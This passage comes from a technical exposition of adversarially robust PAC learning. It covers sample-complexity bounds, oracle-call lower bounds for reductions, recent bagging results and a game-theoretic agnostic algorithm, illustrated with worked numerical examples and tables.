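The number of examples needed does not depend on |U|, but it can be very large. If d and d* are both 10 and every hidden constant is 1, K is about 5,300. The compression bound requires about 720,000 examples for a robust risk of 10%, whereas the corresponding formula for ordinary learning gives 130. If d stays at 10 and d* is 2,047, its largest possible value, K is about 2.4 billion.

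These figures are due more to the method of proof than to the problem. In 2026, Montasser and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri replaced the compression argument with bagging and showed that, given a robust ERM oracle, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice for any perturbation sets.

### What changed from the 2019 algorithm

The compression argument comes from the 2019 paper, where the voters were outputs of a robust ERM oracle. These outputs belong to C, so each voter needed only O(d) stored examples and the final vote needed only O(d*) voters, where d and d* are the dimensions of C. The number of training examples was therefore about d d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For a proper base learner, the 2020 bound is larger by a factor of about d* log² d* because votes among ordinary classifiers replace the oracle.

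The 2019 algorithm runs the robust ERM oracle on every subset of about d training examples, which takes on the order of m^d calls. With 1,000 examples and subsets of 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 subsets. The algorithm then reduces the inflated dataset by keeping one point for each pattern of predictions these classifiers make. The number of patterns is at most of order m^(d d*), so the algorithm works even when the perturbation sets are infinite, but it needs time and memory of that order. The 2020 reduction draws its subsets at random instead of listing them all, which keeps the number of calls modest for finite |U| but gives no bound on it for infinite |U|.

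Attias and Hanneke (2024), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*, extend the compression argument from two labels to regression, where a prediction is a number. One point per pattern is no longer enough, because the errors can vary among points that the classifiers would have treated alike. They instead use a finite set of points that closely approximates all the errors, and they control the extra error this introduces.

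### Earlier reductions to an ERM oracle

Earlier reductions needed far more examples and calls. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, extended a method by Feige, Mansour and Schapire from finite classes to infinite ones. It calls an ERM oracle repeatedly on reweighted perturbations and combines the classifiers into a mixture. Their bound on the number of examples is

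O( (d |U| log |U| + log(1/δ)) / ε² ).

Montasser and colleagues put the number of ERM calls in this approach at |U| log² |U|, up to other factors. Both |U| log |U| and |U| log² |U| grow faster than linearly with |U|. For 2^20 perturbations, with base-2 logarithms, |U| log |U| is about 21 million and |U| log² |U| is about 419 million, while log² |U| is 400.

The two results are only partly comparable because they make different assumptions. Attias and colleagues don't assume that some classifier is perfectly robust. This makes the problem harder and accounts for the ε² in their bound. But they need an ERM oracle, whereas the 2020 reduction needs only a PAC learner.

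The large factor in the number of examples was already avoidable in 2019, when Montasser and colleagues observed that their algorithm could skip sparsification if |U| is finite. The vote then has O(log(m|U|)) voters with O(d) stored examples each, so the number of examples grows only slightly faster than d log |U|, and d* drops out of the leading term. They left open whether a proper learner could match this. Montasser cites a 2022 result by Attias and co-workers that settles the question in the realizable case. A single call to a robust ERM oracle is enough, with about d log |U|/ε examples up to smaller logarithms. A proper learner can't remove the factor log |U| in general, because of the class with private weak spots.

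## Why the number of calls must grow with the logarithm of the perturbation set

The number of training examples the two-loop reduction needs does not depend on |U|, but its number of oracle calls still grows with log² |U|. In the same 2020 paper, Montasser and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any reduction that can call only an ordinary PAC learner needs a number of calls proportional to log |U|.

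Boosting theory already implied that, for some PAC learners, no reduction can reach zero robust training error with fewer calls than this. But the learner in that argument is unusual, because its outputs have a VC dimension proportional to |U| even though the class it learns has VC dimension at most 1. The theorem shows that the lower bound holds even for learners whose outputs have VC dimension 1.

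### What the theorem states

The order of the choices matters:

1. Take any sufficiently large number u and an instance space with at least u^(10u) inputs. The theorem supplies perturbation sets on this space with |U| = u.
2. Choose any reduction, which may know U, and any error level ε.
3. For this reduction, the theorem supplies a class C and a PAC learner for C with error at most ε, whose outputs have VC dimension 1.

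If the training sample has at most u⁹/8 examples, the reduction needs at least

T ≥ log |U| / log(2/ε)

oracle calls to learn C robustly. The limit on the sample hardly matters in practice, since for |U| = 2^20 it is about 2 × 10^53 examples.

The result holds even when the reduction may output any function, which makes it stronger than the result in the paper's first version. According to the published reviews of the paper by Montasser and colleagues, the first version used only two inputs, one of which had a large perturbation set. A reviewer pointed out that a reduction could solve that problem without the base learner, by answering +1 on the other input and −1 everywhere else. The first version excluded this solution only by requiring the output to be a combination of the learner's classifiers. In the final version, the reduction has to get the missing information from the base learner.

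### A hidden target and a chain of classifiers

The construction starts with a pool of u^10 points that serve only as perturbations. Every set of u points from the pool is the perturbation set of two further inputs, one labeled +1 and one labeled −1. This is why the instance space must be so large. Because each set is paired with both labels, U gives the reduction no information about the labels of the points in the pool.

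A classifier h₁ labels half of the pool +1 and the other half −1. The construction divides each half into groups of u points and matches every positive group with a negative one. The target classifier h* differs from h₁ on a random fraction ε/2 of the points in each group. Swapping these points between two matched groups makes one group entirely +1 under h* and the other entirely −1. Each resulting group becomes the perturbation set of one example with the same label. The data are uniformly distributed over these u⁹ examples, and h* has zero robust risk on them.

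Between h₁ and h* there is a chain of classifiers. Each one keeps the labels of its predecessor, except that it corrects a random fraction 1 − ε/2 of the remaining errors in each group. For |U| = 2^20 and ε = 1/3, each classifier corrects five sixths of the errors left by the one before:

| Classifier | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | h₅ | h₆ | h₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left per group of 1,048,576 | 174,763 | 29,127 | 4,855 | 809 | 135 | 22 | 4 |

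One more step would leave less than one error per group, so the chain ends at h₇, and the eighth classifier is h*. Although h₇ is wrong on only about four perturbations in a million, its robust risk is 1 because every example has at least one of those errors in its perturbation set. Every earlier classifier in the chain also has robust risk 1 for the same reason.

The class made up of this chain and h* is very simple, with VC dimension 1 and dual VC dimension 2. Along the chain, the label of a point changes at most once, from wrong to right. Two points can therefore get at most three of the four possible pairs of labels, so they can't be shattered. Three classifiers can't be shattered either, because that would require points whose labels change twice along the chain.

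The base learner has the whole chain of classifiers hard-coded. Given a dataset, it returns the first classifier in the chain whose error on that dataset is at most ε, or h* if no earlier one qualifies. It therefore always meets its guarantee, but never returns a better classifier than the dataset requires.

### Why one call usually advances one step

Suppose the reduction has most recently received the classifier h_s. It then tries to build a dataset on which h_{s+1} fails, so that the learner has to return a later classifier in the chain.

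For each point in that dataset, the probability that h_{s+1} is wrong is at most ε/2. If the reduction knows from a training example that h_s is wrong on the point, h_{s+1} corrects this error with probability 1 − ε/2. If the reduction doesn't know the point's true label, the point was unlikely to be one of the errors in the first place, because only a fraction ε/2 of each group were errors at the start. (A reduction that knew h₁ in advance could use its training examples to skip it. Shuffling the pool at random before defining h₁ prevents this.)

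The expected error of h_{s+1} on the dataset is therefore at most ε/2, whatever weights the reduction gives the points. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds ε with probability at most 1/2. So with probability at least 1/2, the learner returns h_{s+1} or an earlier classifier.

Each step along the chain multiplies the number of hidden errors by ε/2. After T steps, each group still has at least

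|U| × (ε/2)^T

of them. This is at least 1 as long as T ≤ log |U| / log(2/ε), which is where the bound comes from.

### Why one hidden error per group is enough

Suppose x⁺ and x⁻ are two matched examples outside the training sample, and h* is still hidden. Then there are two pool points, z and z′, that have different true labels but got the same label from every classifier the reduction has received. One belongs to U(x⁺) and the other to U(x⁻), and the reduction cannot tell which is which.

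If the reduction's output gives z and z′ the same label, it is wrong on one of them, so one of the two examples is open to attack. If it gives them different labels, it is equally likely to be right on both or wrong on both. In either case, at least one of the two examples is open to attack on average, so the expected robust risk on these examples is at least 1/2.

There are u⁹/2 matched pairs, and a sample of u⁹/8 examples can come from at most a quarter of them. The expected robust risk over the whole distribution is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Montasser and colleagues use a looser count and state a lower bound of 1/4.

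Both figures apply only to runs in which h* stays hidden. The proof shows that this happens with probability at least (1/2)^T, or 1/128 for seven calls, because each of the T calls might skip a step with probability up to 1/2. So the proof rules out a guarantee that holds with very high confidence, but it doesn't show that a typical run fails. The factor of 1/2 is pessimistic, though. On a dataset spread evenly over thousands of points with unknown labels, the error of h_{s+1} would be near or below ε/2, and the learner would almost never have to skip it.

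### Accuracy per call against number of calls

The bound depends on log |U| and on log(2/ε), so a more accurate base learner can reduce the number of calls. For |U| = 2^20, the minimum is 8 calls at error 1/3, 2 calls at error 1/1024, and 1 call at error 2^−19, where the bound is trivial.

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, shows this trade-off. After T rounds with a base learner of error ε, its training error is at most (2√(ε(1 − ε)))^T. On N inflated points, the error is zero once this bound falls below 1/N. The table uses N = 1,000 × 2^20, for 1,000 training examples.

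| Error per call | Fewest calls, by the lower bound | Rounds that suffice for AdaBoost | Examples per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 353 | 6 |
| 1/10 | 5 | 41 | 21 |
| 1/100 | 3 | 13 | 210 |
| 1/1024 | 2 | 8 | 2,149 |
| 2^−19 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 million |

The second column concerns robust risk on new examples and the third only the training set, but both fall roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/ε).

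The last column shows how the number of examples needed depends on accuracy. It uses the rate for ordinary PAC learning, (d + log(1/δ))/ε, with d = 1, δ = 1/3 and a hidden constant of 1. The reduction draws these examples from the inflated dataset, so they require computation but no new training data. Going from error 1/3 to 2^−19 reduces the number of AdaBoost rounds by 349, but each call needs about 175,000 times as many examples. The total over all rounds is lowest at moderate accuracy, with about 860 examples at error 1/10, compared with about 2,200 at error 1/3 and 4.4 million at error 2^−19.

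Another way to reduce the number of sequential rounds would be to keep the error at 1/3 and run many calls in parallel, but this can require exponentially more calls if the reduction is substantial. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2024 result by Karbasi and Larsen that shows this for boosting with a black-box learner.

### Does an exact ERM help?

Montasser and colleagues introduce the theorem by remarking that requiring the base learner to have low VC dimension, to be proper, to be an ERM, or to have finitely many possible outputs doesn't help. The construction directly covers all but the ERM condition. The learner's outputs have VC dimension 1, they all belong to C, and there are only eight when |U| = 2^20 and ε = 1/3.

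For an ERM, the remark holds only if the size of each call is limited. In the realizable case, an exact ERM given the whole inflated dataset makes no errors on it, so it reaches zero robust training error in one call.

Even on the hard construction, a single ERM call can solve a problem that was supposed to take eight. If the ERM is given all u perturbations of one training example, about a million points, it must return h*, because every earlier classifier in the chain is wrong on at least one of them. The learner in the proof is allowed any error up to ε, so on the same points it would return h₁, whose error there is only 1/6.

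The bound does cover an exact ERM that receives few enough points. If a dataset has m₀ points and ε is below 1/m₀, a single mistake already exceeds ε, so the learner in the proof must return the earliest classifier with no mistakes at all. It is then an exact ERM that breaks ties in favour of the earliest classifier. Mislabelling points on purpose doesn't help the reduction either. Once a classifier agrees with h* on every point in the dataset, all later ones do too, and the tie goes to the earliest. Setting ε = 1/(m₀ + 1) gives a version of the bound for ERMs:

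T ≥ log |U| / log(2m₀ + 2).

With |U| = 2^20, the bound requires at least 3 calls of 100 points or 2 calls of 1,000 points, and it becomes trivial at about half a million points per call. If each perturbation set has 3^784 members, as for the small grey image, even an ERM that takes a million points per call needs at least 60 calls.

The theorem therefore applies to two kinds of base learner. One is a PAC learner whose error may stay at ε however much data it receives, and its calls can be any size. The other is an exact ERM whose calls are much smaller than |U|.

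Without that limit, one ERM call can also be enough for low robust risk on new examples. In the realizable case, if an ERM returns a classifier on the inflated dataset, a robust ERM oracle could have returned the same classifier on the clean dataset. The result that Montasser cites for a single robust ERM call therefore also applies here, with about d log |U|/ε training examples. But the ERM must process all the inflated points at once. If the number of training examples cannot grow with |U|, one call is not enough in general, because some classes then require about d* calls even to a robust ERM oracle.

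### One logarithm or two

The 2020 paper by Montasser and colleagues leaves a gap between a lower bound of order log |U| and an upper bound of order log² |U|. For image perturbations, log |U| is proportional to the number of pixels, so a reviewer described the gap as the difference between linear and quadratic growth in the dimension. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of pixels, which multiplies the lower bound by 4 and, once log |U| dominates log m, the upper bound by about 16.

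The second logarithm comes from the outer loop, which a reduction can skip if its training set is allowed to grow in proportion to log |U|. A single run of ZeroRobustLoss then takes only O(log m + log |U|) calls. The lower bound still applies to training sets of this size, which are far below u⁹/8. This simpler reduction is therefore optimal up to a constant factor if d, d* and the accuracy of the base learner are fixed. The lower bound gives no reason to think that a reduction with fewer training examples needs the square of log |U|.

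### What the bound leaves open for particular classes

The theorem fixes the reduction before the class. If the reduction could depend on the class, the hard problem would be trivial, since a learner designed for C could output h* without any data or oracle calls. The theorem therefore limits generic reductions, which must work for every class and every PAC learner.

The base learner in the proof is also unusually unhelpful, because it has the right answer built in and returns it only when nothing else qualifies. One reviewer suggested that the lesson might be not to wrap such an algorithm, and another that one has to choose the right base learner. Both points are fair, since the theorem shows that the PAC guarantee alone is not enough to avoid the log |U| dependence. A reduction may need fewer calls if its base learner offers more than this guarantee.

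The perturbation sets in the proof are also unusual. Every choice of u points from the pool is the perturbation set of some input, whereas the perturbations of an image are its close neighbours. The proof also requires u^(10u) inputs, which excludes many finite instance spaces. There are 2^6272 images with 28 by 28 pixels and 256 grey values, which is enough only for |U| up to 95. Real-valued pixels remove only this second limitation, by making the instance space infinite.

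*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) proves a lower bound that holds for every class, but in a different model. That model counts calls to an attack oracle, which finds perturbations that fool a given classifier. The learner must make on the order of at least log log L such calls, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the best online learner can be forced to make. The result does not bound the number of calls to a base learner.

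Cut-offs on a line show how much the structure of a class can help. If the adversary can shift an input by at most 0.5, each perturbation set is an interval with infinitely many points. But if a cut-off labels both ends of an interval the same way, it labels everything in between that way too. The reduction therefore only has to include the two ends, so 1,000 training examples become 2,000 points. If the base learner returns cut-offs, their majority vote is also a cut-off, and the inner loop's boosting guarantee ensures zero robust training error after 852 rounds, even though |U| is infinite. With an exact ERM, one call on those 2,000 points would be enough.

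## Replacing the outer loop by bagging

The outer loop of the 2020 reduction requires many oracle calls and training examples. In August 2026 Montasser released a preprint with a much simpler way to turn low robust training error into low robust test error. The method trains robust ERMs on random resamples of the training set and takes their majority vote. The number of examples it needs is linear in d and does not depend on d*.

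Leo Breiman introduced bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, in 1996. A bootstrap sample is a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so it contains some examples several times and others not at all. Bagging trains one classifier on each bootstrap sample and combines their predictions by vote. Unlike boosting, it does not use the errors of earlier classifiers to build the next dataset.

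In ordinary learning, a single ERM comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal number of examples. Hanneke removed that factor in 2016 with a vote over many carefully structured subsamples, and Larsen later proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that plain bagging removes it too. Robust learning had far more room for improvement. In February 2025, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner noted in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* that the best known learners still relied on intricate compression schemes and needed a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

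### The algorithm and its guarantee

The algorithm receives m training examples, a failure probability δ and a robust ERM oracle:

1. Set the number of voters, n, to the order of d* + log(1/δ).
2. Pick a length t at random between m/4 and m − 1.
3. Draw t examples with replacement from the first t training examples.
4. Run the robust ERM oracle on this bootstrap sample and keep its output as a voter.
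5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n voters, and output their majority vote.

Montasser's theorem covers the realizable case, with any class of finite VC dimension, any perturbation sets (including infinite ones) and any deterministic robust ERM oracle. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of the vote is

O( (d + log(1/δ)) / m ).

So on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to achieve robust risk ε. If U(x) contains only x, the problem is ordinary learning, which already needs that many examples. Therefore no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for every perturbation set, although some may need fewer examples.

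The 2019 algorithm of Montasser and colleagues uses the same oracle, so the two are directly comparable:

| | 2019 algorithm | Bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, up to logarithms | d d*/ε | d/ε |
| Robust ERM calls | order m^d | order d* + log(1/δ) |
| Further computation | order m^(d d*) | order d* m |

The learner can draw all the bootstrap samples before the first call, so the calls can run in parallel, unlike rounds of boosting.

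Bagging removes the factor log |U| from the number of examples needed by a single robust ERM call on the whole training set, but it requires O(d*) calls and its output is outside the class.

### Why a vote can succeed when every voter fails

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely examples, all labelled +1 and each with infinitely many perturbations. No two classifiers in the class are wrong on the same perturbation, as in the class that defeats every proper learner. The class contains the classifier that always answers +1, but the robust ERM never returns it. Given up to 100 of the examples, the robust ERM returns a classifier that is wrong on exactly one perturbation of each remaining example.

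Each of these classifiers has a robust risk of at least 99%, but the majority vote of three different ones is right everywhere.

To attack a single classifier, the adversary looks for a perturbation that this classifier gets wrong. To attack a vote, it needs one perturbation that at least half of the voters get wrong. Let f_S be the robust ERM's output on a random training set S. The relevant quantity for an example (x, y) is the largest share of training sets that one perturbation can defeat:

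a(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [ f_S(z) ≠ y ].

In the example above, a is almost zero, even though each f_S has a robust risk of at least 99%. The preprint's central lemma shows that a is small for most examples whenever d/m is small.

### Fixing one perturbation per example

The proof fixes one perturbation φ(x) in U(x) for every input x before the training set is drawn, and then considers only whether a classifier f is right at φ(x). This is an ordinary learning problem with the classifiers x ↦ f(φ(x)). Their VC dimension is at most d, because if they label a set of inputs in every possible way, the original class does the same for the corresponding perturbations.

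A robust ERM is correct on every perturbation of its training examples, including the chosen ones. It therefore fits its training data perfectly in the ordinary problem, and ordinary VC theory applies however large U(x) is. Montasser uses a recent bound from work on majority votes of three ERMs. It bounds the share of training sets on which the learner gets a given example wrong. The square of this share, averaged over examples, is at most c d/m for some constant c.

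The bound holds for every choice of φ, so φ(x) can be the perturbation that defeats the largest share of training sets. (If there is no largest share, a perturbation that comes arbitrarily close will do.) The average of a² is then at most c d/m, and Markov's inequality gives, for any threshold θ,

Pr over (x, y) [ a(x, y) ≥ θ ] ≤ c d / (θ² m).

The argument works for the vote because the worst φ depends on the distribution and the oracle, but not on the training set. It does not work for a single robust ERM, because the perturbation that fools f_S changes with S. φ would then have to change with S too, and the outputs would no longer come from one fixed class of VC dimension d.

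### Leaving one example out

The lemma assumes many independent training sets, but the learner has only one. Bagging therefore uses the uniform distribution D over the m training examples in place of the original distribution, and each bootstrap sample is a training set drawn from D. Some classifier in the class is perfectly robust on all m examples, so the lemma applies to D.

To assess the vote on new examples, Montasser removes one example i, bags the other m − 1, and tests the vote on i. If the vote is wrong at some perturbation z of example i, then at least half of the classifiers trained without i are wrong at z.

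A bootstrap sample of m − 1 draws from all m examples misses example i with probability (1 − 1/m)^(m−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37%. A classifier trained on a sample that contains i is right at z, but one trained on a sample that misses i is wrong at z at least half the time. So at least 1/(2e) of all the classifiers, or about 18%, are wrong at z, which means that a is at least 1/(2e) for example i.

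The lemma with θ = 1/(2e) limits the fraction of such examples to 4e² c d/(m − 1), or about 30 c d/(m − 1). So at most about 30 c d training examples defeat the vote trained on the others, however large the training set is. Because the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, a left-out example is as good a test as a new one. The expected robust risk of the vote is therefore of order d/m.

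### From the ideal vote to a short one

By Markov's inequality, an expected risk of order d/m guarantees only a risk of order d/(δm) with probability 1 − δ. The random length t in step 2 replaces the factor 1/δ with an added log(1/δ). Montasser adapts a technique by Ishaq Aden-Ali and co-workers, which trains a vote on the first t examples for each t from m/4 to m − 1 and averages these votes. Example t + 1 can test the vote trained on the first t examples because it was not used in training. A concentration argument over these tests, together with the leave-one-out bound, controls the average robust risk of the votes with high probability.

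The resulting ideal vote averages over every length t and all t^t bootstrap samples of each length, which is too many to compute. Steps 2 to 4 therefore sparsify again, by drawing voters from it at random. This requires the ideal vote to have a margin, so the proof repeats the leave-one-out step with a stricter threshold. On all but a fraction O((d + log(1/δ))/m) of examples, more than 3/4 of the votes are correct at every perturbation. With n of order d* + log(1/δ), sampling changes the share of correct votes by at most 1/8 at every input simultaneously, so more than 5/8 of the sampled votes are correct on these examples.

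This is the only place where d* enters. It determines the number of voters but not the number of examples, whereas in the compression argument it raised both. The theorem is about the rate, though, and the proof gives d/m a coefficient of about 32,000c.

### A second proof by counting

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof of the same realizable bound. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2 instead of drawing with replacement. The ideal vote is then an average over all 2^m subsets of the training set.

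Suppose that for q of the m examples, the vote trained on the other examples is wrong at some perturbation z_i of example i. Fix one such z_i for each of these q examples. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of those give a classifier that is wrong at z_i, so at least a quarter of all subsets give such a classifier. Therefore, at least 1/16 of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong on at least q/5 of the chosen perturbations.

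But a classifier can be wrong at z_i only if its subset omits example i. A particular pattern of q/5 or more errors therefore fixes that many omissions, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets can produce it. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q is at least d, so

1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d × 2^(−q/5).

This is false once q reaches 60d. At most 60d examples can therefore defeat the vote, and its expected robust risk is at most 60d/m. With d = 10, about 6,000 examples bring the expected robust risk down to 10%. This figure includes every constant but applies to the ideal vote over all subsets. To get a high-probability guarantee with sampled subsets, Hanneke and Shaeiri sample a separate vote for each of about 3m/4 lengths. They therefore need roughly m times as many calls as Montasser, who picks a new length at random for each call.

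The counting argument also shows when a proper learner is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number of a class, which is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any vote among members, some member agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the voters dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (k d log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. For cut-offs on a line, k is 2, because the middle cut-off agrees with the majority. The class on which every proper learner fails therefore cannot have a finite projection number.

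### Why fewer than d* calls can fail

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERMs achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proves that in robust learning, no constant number of robust ERM calls is enough in general. For every d and every sample size m, he constructs perturbation sets and a family of classes with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, the largest possible value. Any learner that makes at most d* − 1 robust ERM calls has robust risk above 1/5, with probability at least 1/3, for some class in the family and some realizable distribution.

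When d = 1, d* is 3 and the learner gets two calls. The class has K classifiers, one of which is the hidden target. Each perturbation has a correct label, and at most one classifier mislabels it. Each example comes with a random set A of classifiers that never contains the target and contains each of the others with probability 2999/3000. Its perturbations are the points with the same label as the example that either no classifier or one member of A mislabels. The target therefore has zero robust risk, and every other classifier has a robust risk of almost 1.

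K is so large that after m training examples, about 3,000 other classifiers still fit the data as well as the target does. Two calls are therefore very unlikely to return the target. Suppose they return h₁ and h₂ instead. There is a point p with correct label +1 that fools only h₁, and a point p′ with correct label −1 that fools only h₂:

| | Answer at p | Answer at p′ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1 | −1 |
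| h₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Every other classifier, including the target | +1 | −1 |

Both returned classifiers give p and p′ the same label, so they cannot be used to tell the two points apart. Montasser also hides this information elsewhere by copying all the points into a huge number of blocks and shuffling each block independently. The oracle's choice between equally good classifiers could depend on the shuffling, but two classifiers contain too little information about it to matter across so many blocks.

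A new example almost certainly comes from a block that the learner has not seen. The adversary can almost always use p if the example's label is +1 and p′ if it is −1. The example's label and the order of the two points have four almost equally likely combinations. Whatever labels the learned predictor gives the two points, it is wrong in two of the four combinations, so its expected robust risk is above 0.49.

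A third classifier would break the deadlock, because the majority vote of any three different classifiers is again correct on every perturbation. For general d, each perturbation fools at most 2^d − 1 classifiers. An adversary can split d* − 1 returned classifiers evenly, but the majority vote of any d* different classifiers is perfectly robust.

The phrase "regardless of the number of samples" can mislead, because the perturbation sets depend on m. For d = 1 and m = 10, K is 3,000^11 and |U| is about 2^128. If |U| is fixed instead, a single robust ERM call is enough once m reaches the order of d log |U|/ε. The theorem rules out a learner that makes fewer than d* calls using a sample size that works for all perturbation sets.

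Montasser proves the bound for calls to a robust ERM, which always takes into account all the allowed perturbations of each point it receives. The bound does not automatically cover ordinary ERM calls, because an ordinary ERM can receive a single perturbation with any label. In this construction, however, the same proof applies to ordinary ERM calls. Each perturbation has only itself as a perturbation, and all classifiers agree on the unperturbed inputs, so an ordinary call amounts to a robust one. This extension is not part of the theorem, and it does not cover base learners that return classifiers from outside the class.

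The preprint's upper bound has stronger support than its lower bound. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the upper bound by a different method, but they only describe the lower bound. Montasser also discloses that he used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs, which is another reason to have the lower bound checked independently.

### Bagging with an ordinary learner

Bagging requires a robust ERM oracle, but a reduction to standard learning has only an ordinary learner. In the realizable case, ZeroRobustLoss can replace this oracle, as it did in the outer loop of Montasser and colleagues. Montasser notes that his theorem improves earlier reductions that simulate a robust ERM, and works out the improvement for attack oracles. Neither he nor Hanneke and Shaeiri state the bound for an ordinary learner, but it follows from the two sets of results.

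Let d and d* again be the dimensions of the class of the base learner's outputs. ZeroRobustLoss returns votes from a class with VC dimension O(d d* log d*) and dual VC dimension O(d* log d*). Putting these two numbers into the bagging theorem gives

m = O( (d d* log d* + log(1/δ)) / ε ) training examples and

O( d* log d* + log(1/δ) ) runs of ZeroRobustLoss.

Each run takes O(log m + log |U|) expected calls to the base learner, so the expected total is

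O( (d* log d* + log(1/δ)) × (log m + log |U|) ).

The derivation has several conditions:

- The data must be realizable and |U| finite, because ZeroRobustLoss has to reach zero robust error on every bootstrap sample.
- ZeroRobustLoss must act as a deterministic oracle. As in the compression argument, it is enough to fix all the random bits in advance, including those of the base learner. (Fresh bits for each run also work, because the bound on the average of a² holds for each fixed string of bits and therefore also after averaging over them.)
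- The perfectly robust classifier may lie outside the class of votes. Adding it to that class raises each dimension by at most one.

The table compares the leading terms, leaving out δ and, in the column for examples, logarithms of 1/ε and of the sample-size bound itself:

| Method | Black box | Training examples | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, 2019 | Robust ERM | d d*/ε | m^d |
| Bagging, 2026 | Robust ERM | d/ε | d* |
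| Two boosting loops, 2020 | Ordinary learner | d d*² log² d*/ε | (log m + log \|U\|)² |
| Bagging with ZeroRobustLoss | Ordinary learner | d d* log d*/ε | d* log d* × (log m + log \|U\|) |

One factor of log |U| remains, and the 2020 lower bound shows that it is unavoidable. For fixed d, d* and base-learner accuracy, the combination closes the gap between log |U| and log² |U|, and the number of examples does not grow with |U|.

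The number of examples also falls sharply. If d and d* are both 10 and every hidden constant is 1, the formula gives about 2,300 examples for a robust risk of 10%, compared with 720,000 for the two loops.

Whether bagging reduces the number of calls depends on d*. With a million training examples and 2^20 perturbations each, one run of ZeroRobustLoss on a bootstrap sample takes at most about 4,650 expected calls, while the two loops take about 9.6 million in total. Bagging therefore makes fewer calls if it needs fewer than about 2,070 bootstrap samples. For linear classifiers on the small grey image, d* can be as large as 784, so d* log d* can reach about 7,500 in base 2. The factor it replaces, log m + log |U|, is about 1,260 with a million examples, so if the hidden constants are similar, bagging would make more calls than the two loops.

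Even then, bagging could finish sooner on parallel machines. Its runs of ZeroRobustLoss are independent, so only the roughly 3,100 boosting rounds within each run have to be done in sequence, compared with about 6.4 million for the two loops.

In the realizable case, ZeroRobustLoss is unnecessary if an exact ERM can process a whole inflated bootstrap sample in one call. Then O(d* + log(1/δ)) calls and O((d + log(1/δ))/ε) training examples are enough for any finite |U|, where d and d* are now the dimensions of the class itself. However, each call may have to process up to m|U| points.

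## When no classifier is perfectly robust

In the agnostic case, C may contain no perfectly robust classifier, and ZeroRobustLoss may never finish. The goal is then to come close to OPT, the lowest robust risk of any classifier in C. The main algorithm for this needs an exact ERM oracle instead of a PAC learner.

### A cut-off that ERM gets wrong

ERM minimizes the number of wrong perturbations, so a single call on the inflated dataset can miss the most robust classifier. This can happen even with cut-offs on a line, as Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, show. Their example has n positive examples at 1 and n negative examples at −1, with n perturbations each. For n = 5, the fifty perturbations lie at these points:

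| Examples | Label | Perturbations of each example |
|---|---|---|
| Four | +1 | One at 0, four at 0.75 |
| One | +1 | Five at 0.75 |
| Four | −1 | Five at −0.75 |
| One | −1 | Five at 0 |

Four of the nine perturbations at 0 have the label +1 and five have the label −1, so every classifier misclassifies some of them. A cut-off between 0 and 0.75 makes four errors and a cut-off between −0.75 and 0 makes five, so ERM returns the upper cut-off. But its four errors belong to four different examples, so its robust risk on this dataset is 4/10. The lower cut-off's five errors all belong to one example, so its robust risk is only 1/10.

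For general n, the two robust risks are (n − 1)/(2n) and 1/(2n). With n = 100, ERM returns a classifier with a robust risk of 49.5% when 0.5% is possible. More data would not help, because if new examples are drawn uniformly from the same 2n types, the label −1 stays slightly more common at 0, and ERM on a large sample almost always picks the worse cut-off.

The ratio between the two risks is n − 1, or |U| − 1, and it cannot exceed |U|. The most robust classifier in C gets at most |U| perturbations wrong on each example it fails on. ERM makes no more errors in total than this classifier, and each error can make ERM fail on at most one example. So ERM fails on at most |U| times as many training examples as the most robust classifier does.

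### A game over the perturbations

*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) treats robust learning as a zero-sum game. The adversary spreads one unit of weight over the perturbations of each training example, and the learner chooses a classifier. The adversary's payoff is the weight on perturbations that the classifier misclassifies, averaged over the examples. For any fixed weights, the learner has an ordinary learning problem, which an ERM oracle solves.

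The algorithm plays this game repeatedly:

1. Give every perturbation z of every training example the weight w₁(z) = 1.
2. For each example separately, divide the weights of its perturbations by their sum. Call the results P_t(z).
3. Call the ERM oracle on the inflated dataset with the weights P_t. It returns the classifier h_t with the lowest weighted error.
4. Update the weights. For a perturbation z of an example with label y,

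   w_{t+1}(z) = (1 + η) · w_t(z) if h_t(z) ≠ y, and w_t(z) otherwise.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then output the majority vote of h₁, …, h_T.

Step 2 is the main difference from α-Boost. Boosting shifts weight from one example to another, so an example that no classifier can classify robustly would keep gaining weight. In the game, every example keeps the same total weight, and only the division of that weight among its perturbations changes.

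On the ten examples above, a step size of η = 1 corrects the choice of cut-off after one round:

| | Round 1 | Every later round |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at 0 for each of the four positive examples | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Weighted error of the upper cut-off | 8% | 13.3% |
| Weighted error of the lower cut-off | 10% | 10% |
| ERM returns | Upper cut-off | Lower cut-off |

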